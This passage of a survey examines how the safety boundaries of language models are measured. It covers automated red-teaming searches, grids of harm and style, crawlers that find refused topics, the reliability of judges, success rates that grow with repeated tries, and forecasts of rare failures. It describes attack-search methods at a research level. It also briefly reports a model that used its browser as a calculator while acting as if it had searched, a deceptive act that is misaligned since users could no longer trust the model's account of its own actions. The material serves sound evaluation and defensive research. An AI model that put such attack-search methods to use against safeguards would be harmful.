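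| Method | Overall variety | Variety of style | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Reward for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Hong and colleagues' novelty reward | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Assigned goals, single attempts | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Assigned goals, reward for new style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The style reward made the probes far more varied than a reward for success alone, but lowered success by 17 points. The exact ranking is less certain because each row with training is an average of three runs, and results for the novelty reward varied widely between runs.

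The success rates count any reply that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged, whether or not it met the assigned goal. When the researchers counted only replies that met the goal, success fell to 15% for single attempts and about 3% for the methods with several attempts. The attacking model had mostly learned to trigger the moderation tool regardless of the goal. A long list of goals therefore doesn't guarantee wide coverage, and testers have to check each failure against its assigned goal.

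### Grids of harm and style

Another approach defines the kinds of failure to look for in advance. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid that crosses ten kinds of harm with ten styles of request, such as role play or misspelling. Each of the 100 cells holds one probe. In each round, the program picks a stored probe and a different cell, favouring cells whose probes are weak. A model rewrites the probe to fit the new cell, and the target model answers it. The judge compares this answer with the answer to the cell's existing probe, and the program keeps the probe that produced the more unsafe one.

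The search compares each probe only with others in its own cell, so a very effective one can't displace probes in other cells. A rewritten version of it may still work for another kind of harm. The search did worse when the researchers wrote each new probe from scratch or rewrote probes only within their own cells.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92 of the 100 stored probes worked against small Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, and 98 against two other small models. Samvelyan and colleagues report these figures as attack success rates, but the figures are closer to a measure of coverage, the share of cells in which the search found a probe that worked. They are not the share of all attempts that succeeded, because the program had already thrown away the weaker probes.

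#### A small grid with numbers

In an invented example, two searches each send 900 probes to the same model. The first is trained only to elicit violations, and the second sends 100 probes to each cell of a three-by-three grid. Each entry shows violations out of probes sent, with the first search on the left.

| | Plain question | Role play | Misspelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hate** | 0/10, 0/100 | 2/20, 12/100 | 0/10, 4/100 |
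| **Fraud** | 5/50, 10/100 | 630/700, 90/100 | 3/40, 8/100 |
| **Self-harm** | 0/20, 0/100 | 0/40, 3/100 | 0/10, 1/100 |

The success-only search found 640 violations in four of the nine cells, an attack success rate of 71%. The even search found only 128, a rate of 14%, but they covered seven cells. Both searches tested the same model, and the rates differ because the success-only search sent 700 of its probes to the cell where the model was weakest.

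The first search also tried every cell, but too few times. If the model fails on 4% of misspelled hate requests, the chance of no failures in ten probes is $0.96^{10}$, or about 66%. Even 100 probes without a failure are consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. A coverage report should therefore include the number of probes per cell.

#### Choosing the categories

Someone has to choose the grid's rows and columns, and a failure that fits none of them has no cell. Keeping only one probe per cell also hides how many different probes would work there. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps several per cell. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) drops the grid and groups probes by how similar their text is.

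Testers can also define the categories after the search. In *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (2026), a contest between tools for testing a car assistant, the organisers pooled every failure the tools found, sorted the failures into clusters, and counted how many clusters each tool had reached. A tool could reach every cluster and still miss a kind of failure that no tool found. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) combines a count of six preset threat categories with a score for how far each failure lies from known ones.

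### From a list of examples to a written policy

Many searches start from a fixed list of forbidden requests and count how many the target eventually grants. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that no such list can cover every risk, and that a model may memorise the list during safety training. It instead gives the attacking model a written rule and counts any violation of it. When the policy changes, testers edit the rule rather than collect new examples.

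Their rules are the 14 categories of unsafe content in Llama Guard, a safeguard classifier from Meta. For each rule, the attacking model writes thousands of probes. A probe counts as working only if the target gives an unsafe reply five times out of five, and near-copies of earlier probes don't count. A rule counts as covered if more than a tenth of the probes work:

$$\text{Coverage}=\frac{1}{14}\sum_{p=1}^{14}\mathbf{1}\!\left(\frac{u_p}{M}>0.1\right)$$

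Here $M$ is the number of probes written for each rule, and $u_p$ is the number of distinct probes that worked for rule $p$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Hu and colleagues covered 9 of the 14 rules for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and 11 for models from the Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families. An uncovered rule isn't necessarily safe, because a rule could have 900 distinct working probes out of 10,000 and still count as uncovered. Coverage also depends heavily on the search. When the researchers trained the attacking model further on its own successes, coverage of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 9 rules to 13, although the target hadn't changed. To compare two versions of its model by this measure, a company has to keep the attacking model, the judge and the number of probes the same.

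An attacking model can cover more rules without finding more kinds of failure within each. The model that covered 13 rules wrote working probes on about 182 distinct topics per rule, slightly fewer than the 196 before training. When the researchers removed near-duplicates from its training data, it reached 346 topics but covered 12 rules instead of 13.

A written policy brings the search closer to what a company needs to know, but it makes replies harder to judge, because the judge must decide whether a reply breaks a general rule rather than check whether it contains one listed thing. Like the others, this coverage measure counts violations but not over-refusals.

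### Searching for refused topics

The same kind of loop can look for refusals. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, built a crawler that tries to list every topic a model won't discuss, with no list to start from. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The researchers write the opening of the model's reply, or of its private reasoning, so that the model continues by naming sensitive topics.
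2. A program removes topics it has already seen.
3. The model writes six requests about each new topic and then tries to answer them. If it refuses at least half, the topic counts as refused.
4. Refused topics become starting points for the next round, much as a web crawler follows links from page to page.

The third step matters because a model's description of its own rules may be wrong, and the researchers' opening words may influence the list. The threshold is rough. A topic on which a model refuses 40% of requests has about a 46% chance of at least three refusals in six, so it could easily be listed in one run and missing from the next. Other searches locate the boundary more precisely by looking for individual requests that a model refuses about half the time.

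#### The check against known refusals

Developers rarely publish what they train a model to refuse, but the public training data for Tulu-3, an open model, covers 36 topics for refusal. The crawler found 83% of them, while asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 77%. The researchers' breakdown by category adds up to 30 topics for the crawler and 28 for asking, although their abstract gives 31 for the crawler. Asking was also quicker, so this test provides little evidence that the crawler's added complexity is worthwhile.

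Both methods found all 16 topics in the categories about harm, such as privacy and misinformation. The six topics that both missed mostly concern the kind of request rather than its subject. Four involve treating the model as a person, such as by sharing a dream with it or asking for its recommendations. A crawler that moves from one sensitive subject to the next is unlikely to come across these. An early version, which tested each topic by inserting it into a fixed question, missed even more refusals of this type.

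Recall measures only how much of the known list the crawler found, not how many of the other topics it listed were mistakes. The known list records the topics a model was trained to refuse, but the model may still answer requests about them.

#### Political topics

Rager and colleagues then crawled models whose training data is secret. The models refused requests about mostly the same illegal activities but differed sharply on politics. DeepSeek-R1-70B, a Chinese company's reasoning model built on Meta's Llama, refused requests about Taiwan, human rights, sensitive historical events and other subjects whose discussion the Chinese Communist Party restricts. Llama-3.3-70B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 answered requests about those first three subjects. The best argument for the crawler is that asking DeepSeek-R1-70B for its forbidden topics hadn't revealed these refusals.

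The US company Perplexity had retrained a DeepSeek model to remove this censorship, and its own fixed test detected no censorship in the result. The crawler found ten groups of political topics that a compressed version of the retrained model still refused. A compressed version stores the model's numbers less precisely to save computing power. The full version refused none of the ten. Perplexity had tested the full version but was serving the compressed one to customers, and it fixed the problem in April 2025. A map of a model's boundary may therefore be wrong for a compressed copy.

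Some suppression doesn't look like a refusal. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek on a fixed list of topics and found that 12 produced an error or an empty reply. For another 72, the model's reasoning mentioned the topic but its final answer contained none of the keywords from the request. Some of those answers may have been plain refusals, which a crawler would catch, or may have discussed the topic in different words. But if an answer avoids the subject without refusing, a judge that checks only for refusals would record it as compliance.

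#### Limits of the crawler

Rager and colleagues note that the crawler finds only refusals that the model can put into words, and a model may refuse a topic every time without ever naming it as forbidden. The method also needs access to the start of the model's reply, which Anthropic's API allowed at the time but OpenAI's and Google's did not. It can't show whether a refusal was deliberate or an accident of training.

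A content policy can also treat requests on the same topic differently. All the models refused requests about cybersecurity, but Anthropic's policy, for example, allows some cybersecurity requests and forbids others. In Jordan's experiments, described earlier, models often refused because of the kind of help requested rather than the topic. Testers can use the crawler's list to choose topics to check for over-refusal, but they then have to write both allowed and forbidden requests on each one.

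### Real users and unrecognised harms

An automated search can't show how often real users meet a failure. Perez and colleagues' 3.7% is a share of the questions that Gopher wrote, and nobody knows how often users would ask similar ones. To estimate the rate in real use, a company needs to know how common each kind of request is:

$$F=\sum_c u_c f_c$$

Here $u_c$ is the share of users' requests that fall in cell $c$, and $f_c$ is the model's failure rate there. In the invented grid, the model fails on 90% of role-play requests about fraud. If one user request in 10,000 falls in this cell, it causes 9 failures per 100,000 requests. A cell with a 2% failure rate that receives one request in ten would cause 200. The search estimates only $f_c$, and the estimate is biased if the search has already selected the probes that work best.

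Hu and colleagues try to narrow this gap by scoring how closely each probe resembles real users' prompts. Their score measures whether the wording is plausible, not how often people make the request. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a stronger criticism, made after the public exercise at DEF CON, that red teaming can't effectively assess harms that arise when people use AI in society. Some of those harms may not be visible in a single conversation.

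Harms that the judge misses are a more serious problem in a search than in a fixed test set. With a fixed set, a weak judge undercounts violations, but a better judge can rescore the replies later. In a search, the judge's score also determines which probes the attacking model writes next. If the judge misses a flattering stereotype, the attacking model gets no reward for it and stops writing probes of that kind, so there may be few such replies left to check. Perez and colleagues suggest lowering the score at which a reply counts as harmful, which catches more violations but produces more false alarms for people to review. Testers can also have people read some of the replies that the judge passed, especially those from the early rounds, before the search has narrowed.

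## How answers are judged and the boundary is measured

A judge's errors can distort the results of every method, not only automated search, because each compliance rate or attack success rate depends on how a person or program classifies the replies. Published studies rarely explain how they classify them.

### What counts as a success

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or left the decision to their judge model. Since 66 of the papers reported an attack success rate, at least 13 must have done so without defining harm.

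The researchers then tested how much the choice of judge matters. They ran an automated attack on two old open models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using the same 520 harmful requests for each. One researcher labelled all 1,040 replies by hand under a written rule and counted 48 successes. Eight judges from the published papers scored the same replies. One searched for refusal phrases, three were classifiers, and four were prompts for GPT-4o.

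| Judge | Success rate, Llama 2 | Success rate, Llama 3 | Successes missed | False alarms | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | | | |
| Refusal-phrase search | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | .69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | .79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | .65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | .21 |
| GPT-4o, scale of 1 to 5, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | .65 |
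| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 | .76 |
| GPT-4o, scale of 0 to 10, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 | .71 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | .81 |

The last column is Cohen's kappa, a version for two judges of the agreement measure that Anthropic used in 2022. It corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

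Here $p_o$ is the share of replies on which the judge and the human labels agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by luck, given how often each of them says "success". OpenAI Moderation, the company's tool for flagging harmful text, agreed with the human labels on 960 of the 1,040 replies, or 92.3%. But nearly all the replies were failures, so chance alone would produce 90.3% agreement. Kappa is therefore

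$$\frac{0.923-0.903}{1-0.903}\approx0.21$$

A judge that called every reply harmless would agree with the labels 95.4% of the time but have a kappa of zero. Reporting only a judge's raw agreement with people can therefore make a nearly useless judge look excellent.

All eight judges gave the same verdict on 928 of the replies, mostly because the model had plainly refused. They disagreed on the other 112, which contained 39 of the 48 labelled successes, so they were least consistent on the replies that determine the success rate.

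Two of the judges would lead to opposite conclusions about which model is weaker. The attack worked more often on Llama 2 according to the HarmBench classifier, and more often on Llama 3 according to OpenAI Moderation. The human labels show almost no difference between the models. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, 14 of which were requests for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation raised 34 false alarms on Llama 3, and the phrase search identified 32 of those replies as refusals. OpenAI Moderation checks only the reply, so a refusal that mentions bombs can set it off. After a correction for testing several judges, only OpenAI Moderation showed a statistically significant difference between the models, and that difference came largely from its false alarms.

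A scoring threshold can matter as much as the judge. Wan and colleagues counted a score of 3 or more on a scale of 1 to 5 as a success, which gave a success rate of 4.6%. Some papers count only the maximum score, which would have cut the rate to 1.3% from the same scores.

### Doing what was asked and causing harm

Judges disagree partly because they assess different things, such as whether the model did what was requested or whether the reply could cause harm. Wan and colleagues describe a case in which Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding someone's underwear. The model had complied, in a sense, but nobody would believe the story. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier treated it as parody.

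The researchers' rule for the human labels depended on the severity of the request. For requests about weapons or hacking, a reply that offered steps counted as a success even if the steps would not work. For requests about fake news or insults, the reply had to be capable of causing harm, so obvious jokes did not count. This rule is reasonable, but a different one would have produced different success rates and kappas. In addition, a single annotator assigned the labels and could not check some of the claims. Someone who can program can tell whether code would run, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. The kappas therefore measure agreement with one careful reader, and a different reader could change the ranking of the judges.

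A company testing its own policy is in a better position because each rule can specify what counts as a violation. A model breaks a rule against insulting people with slurs by writing the insult, whether or not anyone is hurt. An exception for disclosed parody, like the one in Anthropic's policy, requires the judge to consider how a reader would understand the text. To identify over-refusals, the judge mainly has to decide whether the model helped with requests that the policy allows.

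### Errors that grow with the number of tries

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results for judges. The researchers attacked four open models with five methods and collected human ratings of 6,642 replies. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four widely used judges were right only slightly more than half the time. Neither moving the threshold for harm nor averaging the judges' scores helped. On some kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong, so a majority vote among judges cannot replace human labels.

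The near-chance accuracy in *A Coin Flip for Safety* seems to contradict the 98.4% raw agreement of the best judge in the comparison by Wan and colleagues. The difference probably comes mainly from the choice of replies. To save money, *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected human ratings only for replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful. That removed nearly all the plain refusals, which any judge gets right, and left the doubtful cases. A judge can be near chance on doubtful cases and still be highly accurate overall. The selection also means that the study can't show how many harmful replies the first judge missed.

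False alarms do the most damage when an attack makes many attempts and needs only one success. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 tries is

$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx63\%$$

An attack could therefore be counted as successful on most requests even if the model never broke its policy. One method in the study, Best-of-N, tries each request up to 10,000 times with small random changes to the text. In one comparison it had the highest success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged replies that people confirmed as harmful.

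Judges' accuracy also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that they are better at recognising explicit content such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A judge can also label identical replies differently. Larsen found 154 requests for which Qwen 2.5 had written the same reply five times. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave mixed labels to the replies for 9 of these requests (5.8%), so some apparent changes in the model's behaviour came from the judge. For Llama 3.1, this happened with only 1 of 643 such requests.

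### When two success rates can be compared

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and each must be a valid measurement of its quantity. They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial that reports two-year survival for patients on a new drug and three-year survival for those on the old one. A higher rate for the new drug would not show that it was better.

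One jailbreak paper reported that its method succeeded on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for an established attack. But the new method generated 392 replies to each request and kept the one that looked most harmful, while the established attack got a single reply. Most of the advantage could have come from the extra tries. If a request has a 1% chance of success per try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is $1-0.99^{392}$, or about 98%.

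Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a high temperature, with no jailbreak. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, also with about 50 tries. Repetition alone did nearly as well as the best jailbreak, although the five-point gap is approximate because the judges were not identical.

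Success on the first try is close to what an ordinary user would encounter, while success within 50 tries is closer to what a persistent user could obtain. Both are worth knowing, but a report has to make clear which one it gives.

The second condition, valid measurement, can fail when requests don't clearly violate the policy being tested. The 160 requests were supposed to violate the policies of large AI companies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. The earlier study had reported a success rate above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented it as a failure of OpenAI's policy. Many of those successes may have been correct answers to allowed requests.

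Measurement can also fail because a judge makes different errors on different models. Suppose a model's true violation rate is $\alpha$, and the judge flags a share $t$ of real violations and a share $f$ of harmless replies. The expected success rate is then

$$E(\text{ASR})=t\,\alpha+f\,(1-\alpha)$$

Using the same judge for two models does not make the comparison fair, even if the judge is equally accurate on both. In an example from the paper, both models have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's replies. The expected measured rate can still be 46% for one model and 60% for the other, if the judge flags 76% of violations and 16% of harmless replies from the first model, but 90% and 30% from the second.

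Testers who know both error rates can undo the bias by solving for $\alpha$:

$$\alpha=\frac{\text{ASR}-f}{t-f}$$

For the second model this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5, the true rate. To estimate $t$ and $f$, people have to label a sample of each model's replies, including some the judge passed. The sample has to be fairly large when violations are rare, because a small error in $f$ can then exceed the violation rate.

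These conditions apply when a tester turns failures into a rate and compares it with another rate. They aren't needed to establish a single failure. If someone checks a reply against the policy and finds a violation, the violation is real whatever the judge's error rates are.

### Searching for the boundary

Even with a perfect judge, most requests are little help in locating a model's boundary, because the model always answers them or always refuses. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proposes Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which searches for requests that a model handles correctly about half the time.

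The method places models and requests on the same scale, using a formula from the theory of exams called the Rasch model. Each model $m$ has an ability $\theta_m$, and each request $x$ has a difficulty $\beta_x$. The chance that the model passes is

$$P(\text{pass})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m-\beta_x)}}$$

A model passes if it refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless request that looks harmful. Each kind of request has its own ability scale, so a model that refuses everything would have a very high ability on harmful requests and a very low ability on harmless ones.

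Suppose a model has an ability of 1. For a request of difficulty 0, the chance of a pass is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. For a request of difficulty 1, ability and difficulty cancel out and the chance is exactly 50%. The search rewards requests according to how close the pass rate $p$ is to one half:

$$r=1-2\,|p-0.5|$$

| Difficulty | Chance of a pass | Expected passes in 40 tries | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
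| 0 | 73% | 29 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 5% | 2 | 0.09 |

Requests with $p$ near 50% are the most useful because the information each try gives about ability is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This product is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% and 0.0475 when $p$ is 95%, so a tester would need about five tries on an easy request at 95% to learn as much as from one try on a boundary request at 50%.

#### Building the scale

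Wang and colleagues started with a pool of plain requests and a list of changes that make a request harder to handle correctly, such as a fictional setting. They combined these at random and sent each resulting request 40 times to each of nine open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. With 40 tries, the measured pass rate has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way when the true rate is 50%. They kept a request if at least one model passed it between 20% and 80% of the time, which left 293 harmful requests and 299 harmless ones. They then chose the model abilities and request difficulties that best fitted all the results together.

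The order of requests on the nine-model scale hardly changed when the researchers refitted it with each model left out in turn, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. The difficulty values of individual requests changed more than random variation would explain, so the scale is better for ranking requests than for assigning them exact values.

#### The search loop

If a new model is much stronger or weaker than the original nine, few of the stored requests will be near its boundary. The method then searches for new ones:

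1. The program picks a plain request, favouring those that have led to pass rates near one half.
2. It chooses how many changes to make, up to a set limit, and which ones.
3. For safety requests, a language model combines them into a single request.
4. The program sends the request to the target several times and calculates the reward.
5. It keeps the request if the pass rate is close enough to one half. If the request was too easy, it tends to make more changes next time, and if it was too hard, fewer.

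The loop stops when it uses up its budget or goes a set number of rounds without finding anything new. It needs only the model's replies, so outsiders can use it on commercial systems.

To check the search, the researchers ran it on each of the original nine models, aiming for about 50 requests per model. They then sent the resulting requests to all nine models and calculated each request's difficulty. If the search had worked, the scale should predict a pass rate near 50% for the model the search targeted. For harmless requests, the average prediction was 48% to 61%, depending on the model. For harmful requests, it was 47% to 63% for seven models, but 71% for Mistral Nemo and 83% for a small DeepSeek model.

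The search found harmful requests that the DeepSeek model refused about half the time, although its overall ability on the scale implied that it would refuse 83% of them. The model may have weaknesses that the other eight don't share, which a single number for ability can't describe. A tester who relied on the scale alone would overestimate how safe the model is on such requests.

#### New models

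The researchers also tested five models from other developers. Falcon-H1R-7B was the most extreme, with an ability of 3.60 on harmful requests and −2.20 on harmless ones. These values imply that on requests of difficulty 0, which a reference model of average ability would pass half the time, Falcon refuses 97% of the harmful requests but answers only 10% of the harmless ones. It would have looked like the best of the five if the researchers had tested only harmful requests.

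Falcon was outside the range of the nine original models on both scales, so the researchers searched for new requests near its boundary. On harmful requests, a short test using only part of the stored set had put its ability at 4.91, compared with 3.60 from the full set. With the new requests added, the short and full tests gave 3.12 and 3.28. But for another model, phi-4, the two estimates still differed by about half a point after the new requests were added, so the search doesn't always make a short test reliable.

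The search gives no reward for requests that the model always gets wrong, so testers still need other probes far from the boundary. They also have to check the new requests against the policy, because a change meant to make a harmless request look suspicious may make it violate the policy.

### Asking the model to predict its refusals

Asking a model what it will refuse would take much less work than measuring its refusals. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested this approach with 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, ranging from plainly safe questions to plainly harmful demands. Each request had two paraphrases. The model first predicted whether it would refuse and gave its confidence, then received the same request in a new conversation. Gondil grouped the requests by how often the model actually refused them.

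| Share of tries refused | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 93.8% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 68.7% |
| 20–40% | 75.0% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
| 60–80% | 75.0% | 78.8% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| 80–100% | 100% | 96.5% | 95.8% | 98.9% |
| **All requests** | **93.0%** | **95.7%** | **88.9%** | **80.0%** |

Each entry is the share of predictions that were correct. Three of the models predicted well overall, but much less well for requests they sometimes answered and sometimes refused. Some of that decline is unavoidable. If a model refuses a request on two tries out of three, a fixed prediction can be right at most two thirds of the time, however well the model predicts its own behavior in general.

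Llama predicted that it would refuse many requests that it then answered, so relying on its predictions would exaggerate how restrictive it is. Confidence scores were useful for Sonnet 4.5, which was right 98.3% of the time when it gave the highest confidence. They were of little use for GPT-5.2, which gave the highest confidence for 80% of its wrong predictions.

People's guesses about the boundary were also unreliable. Gondil had labelled a third of the requests "borderline", but the models refused only 0.3% of those. They refused 57% of the requests labelled "likely harmful", and most of the wrong predictions were in that group. A tester who wrote probes only around the "borderline" requests would have missed the actual boundary.

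#### Are borderline requests really rare?

At most one request per model had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. Gondil concludes that models are rarely ambiguous and that requests cluster into "almost always comply" and "almost always refuse".

The experiment had too few tries per request to find many refusal rates between 40% and 60%. Each request had three versions, and 900 results for 300 requests means about one try per version. With three tries, the only possible refusal rates are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. One request had a rate of 50%, so it must have had an even number of tries rather than the usual three.

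If a model's true refusal rate for a request is 50%, three tries would give the following results:

| Refusals in three tries | Measured rate | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 33% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 67% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 100% | 12.5% |

A quarter of such requests would look consistent, and the rest would fall into the two middle groups in Gondil's table. Those groups contained 18 of the 300 requests for Llama, between 32 and 38 for the Claude models, and 75 for GPT-5.2. Some of these requests may have true rates near one half. Others may have one wording that the model always refuses and two that it always answers, and three tries are too few to tell which explanation is right.

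Larsen's data, with 20 tries per request, are better suited to the question but don't settle it. For 7.9% of the harmful requests, the most common of three labels (refusal, partial answer and full compliance) covered only 40% to 60% of the tries. The refusal rate for such a request can fall well outside that range. One of Larsen's examples had 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full answers, so its most common label covered 55% of the tries but its refusal rate was only 10%. Another example, a request for a copyrighted passage, had 10 refusals in 20 tries. Requests refused about half the time therefore exist, at least for small models. The search by Wang and colleagues produced dozens of similar cases for each model, but it looked for them deliberately, so it can't show how common they are among ordinary requests.

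To measure a rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 100 tries. The tester can save tries by running each request five or ten times first, then running more only for those with mixed results. A request with a true rate of 50% has a 6% chance of giving the same result five times in a row and a 0.2% chance of doing so ten times.

### When a test finds no failures

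Some violations are so rare that a test may find none. That does not mean the rate is zero. Suppose each try has the same independent chance $p$ of a failure. The chance of no failures in $n$ tries is

$$(1-p)^n$$

To get an upper limit with 95% confidence, find the value of $p$ that would make a run without failures only 5% likely:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3$$

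When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a tester sends 300 requests and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/300, or 1%. A product that receives a million such requests a day could produce 10,000 failures and still have a 5% chance of passing the test. To lower this limit to one in 10,000, the tester needs 30,000 requests without a failure.

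The limit applies only to the population from which the tries are a random sample. If a tester sends one request 300 times, the result covers only that request. If the 300 requests come from a published test set, the result covers requests of that kind, which may be much easier or harder than what users send. Sending 30 requests ten times each provides less evidence than sending 300 different ones, because tries of the same request tend to have the same outcome.

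The calculation also assumes that the judge recognises every failure. If it recognises only a share $s$ of them, the limit rises to $3/(ns)$. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier recognised 27 of the 48 successful attacks, or 56%. At that rate, the limit after 300 tries without a recorded failure would be about 1.8% instead of 1%.

### Forecasting rare failures

An upper limit on a model's failure rate can't show whether the model has improved. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a coding model before and after extra training to prevent a security mistake. Two thousand tries of each version typically produce no failures, which puts both rates below 0.15% but doesn't show which is lower. It took a few hundred thousand tries to find that out by counting failures.

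The researchers instead estimate the original model's failure rate from a modified version that fails often. The extra training changed the probability of each possible next token. To make the modified version, they reverse that change and then push further in the same direction. They measure how often this version fails, then use the token probabilities in its failed replies to calculate how quickly the rate falls as they undo the push. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. About 1,000 labelled replies were enough to estimate rates as low as one in 100,000.

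The method needs the full token probabilities of both versions of the model, so it suits developers and people who study open models. It also assumes that the failure rate changes in a regular way between the altered model and the original. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses the internal states of the unaltered model to identify partly written replies that seem to be heading towards a failure, then samples more continuations of those replies.

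#### From a small test to a large number of users

Both methods estimate how often a specified failure occurs. A company also needs to know how bad the worst of many thousands of requests will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability that each request in a small test would produce a harmful reply, even when the reply it actually produced was harmless. They then looked at how the highest probability grows with the number of requests. If $Q(n)$ is the probability for the worst request in $n$, they found that roughly

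$$-\log Q(n)=C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest requests in the test.

In an invented example, the worst of 100 requests has a one in a million ($10^{-6}$) chance of a harmful reply, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in requests, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 requests and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 requests would then have about a one in 60 chance of a harmful reply, even though no request in the test of 1,000 had more than a one in 10,000 chance.

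Jones and colleagues tested the formula on Claude models from 2024, using requests for information about dangerous substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate but lower than the probability of a harmful answer of any kind. The forecasts also assume that later requests come from the same source as the test requests, which would not be true of attackers who adapt to the model.

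#### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tried to make the test resemble real use. The researchers removed identifying details from past ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A judge model then counted violations in 20 categories, including disallowed sexual content and deceiving the user. Because the conversations are a random sample, the result reflects how often users make each kind of request.

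The researchers compared these forecasts with what happened after release. Among categories of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, was right 54% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Its largest error was for a behaviour in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the live product.

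The same judge produced both the forecasts and the rates after release, so good agreement between them shows that the simulation predicts what the judge will flag. A kind of violation that the judge always misses would be absent from both.

Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method with public conversations. When the researchers replayed 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. The forecasts from public data are still accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, at least for ChatGPT, the source of the public conversations.

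Simulations still cannot reliably detect very rare failures. The researchers set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, which is also the limit that the $3/n$ rule gives for 100,000 conversations without a failure. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has less than a 10% chance of including it.

A forecast can also fail because the test lacks the kind of request that causes trouble. If one request in 10,000 is of that kind, a random test of 1,000 requests has about a 90% chance of containing none. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proposes training models so that their riskiest replies in a small test better predict their riskiest replies in use.

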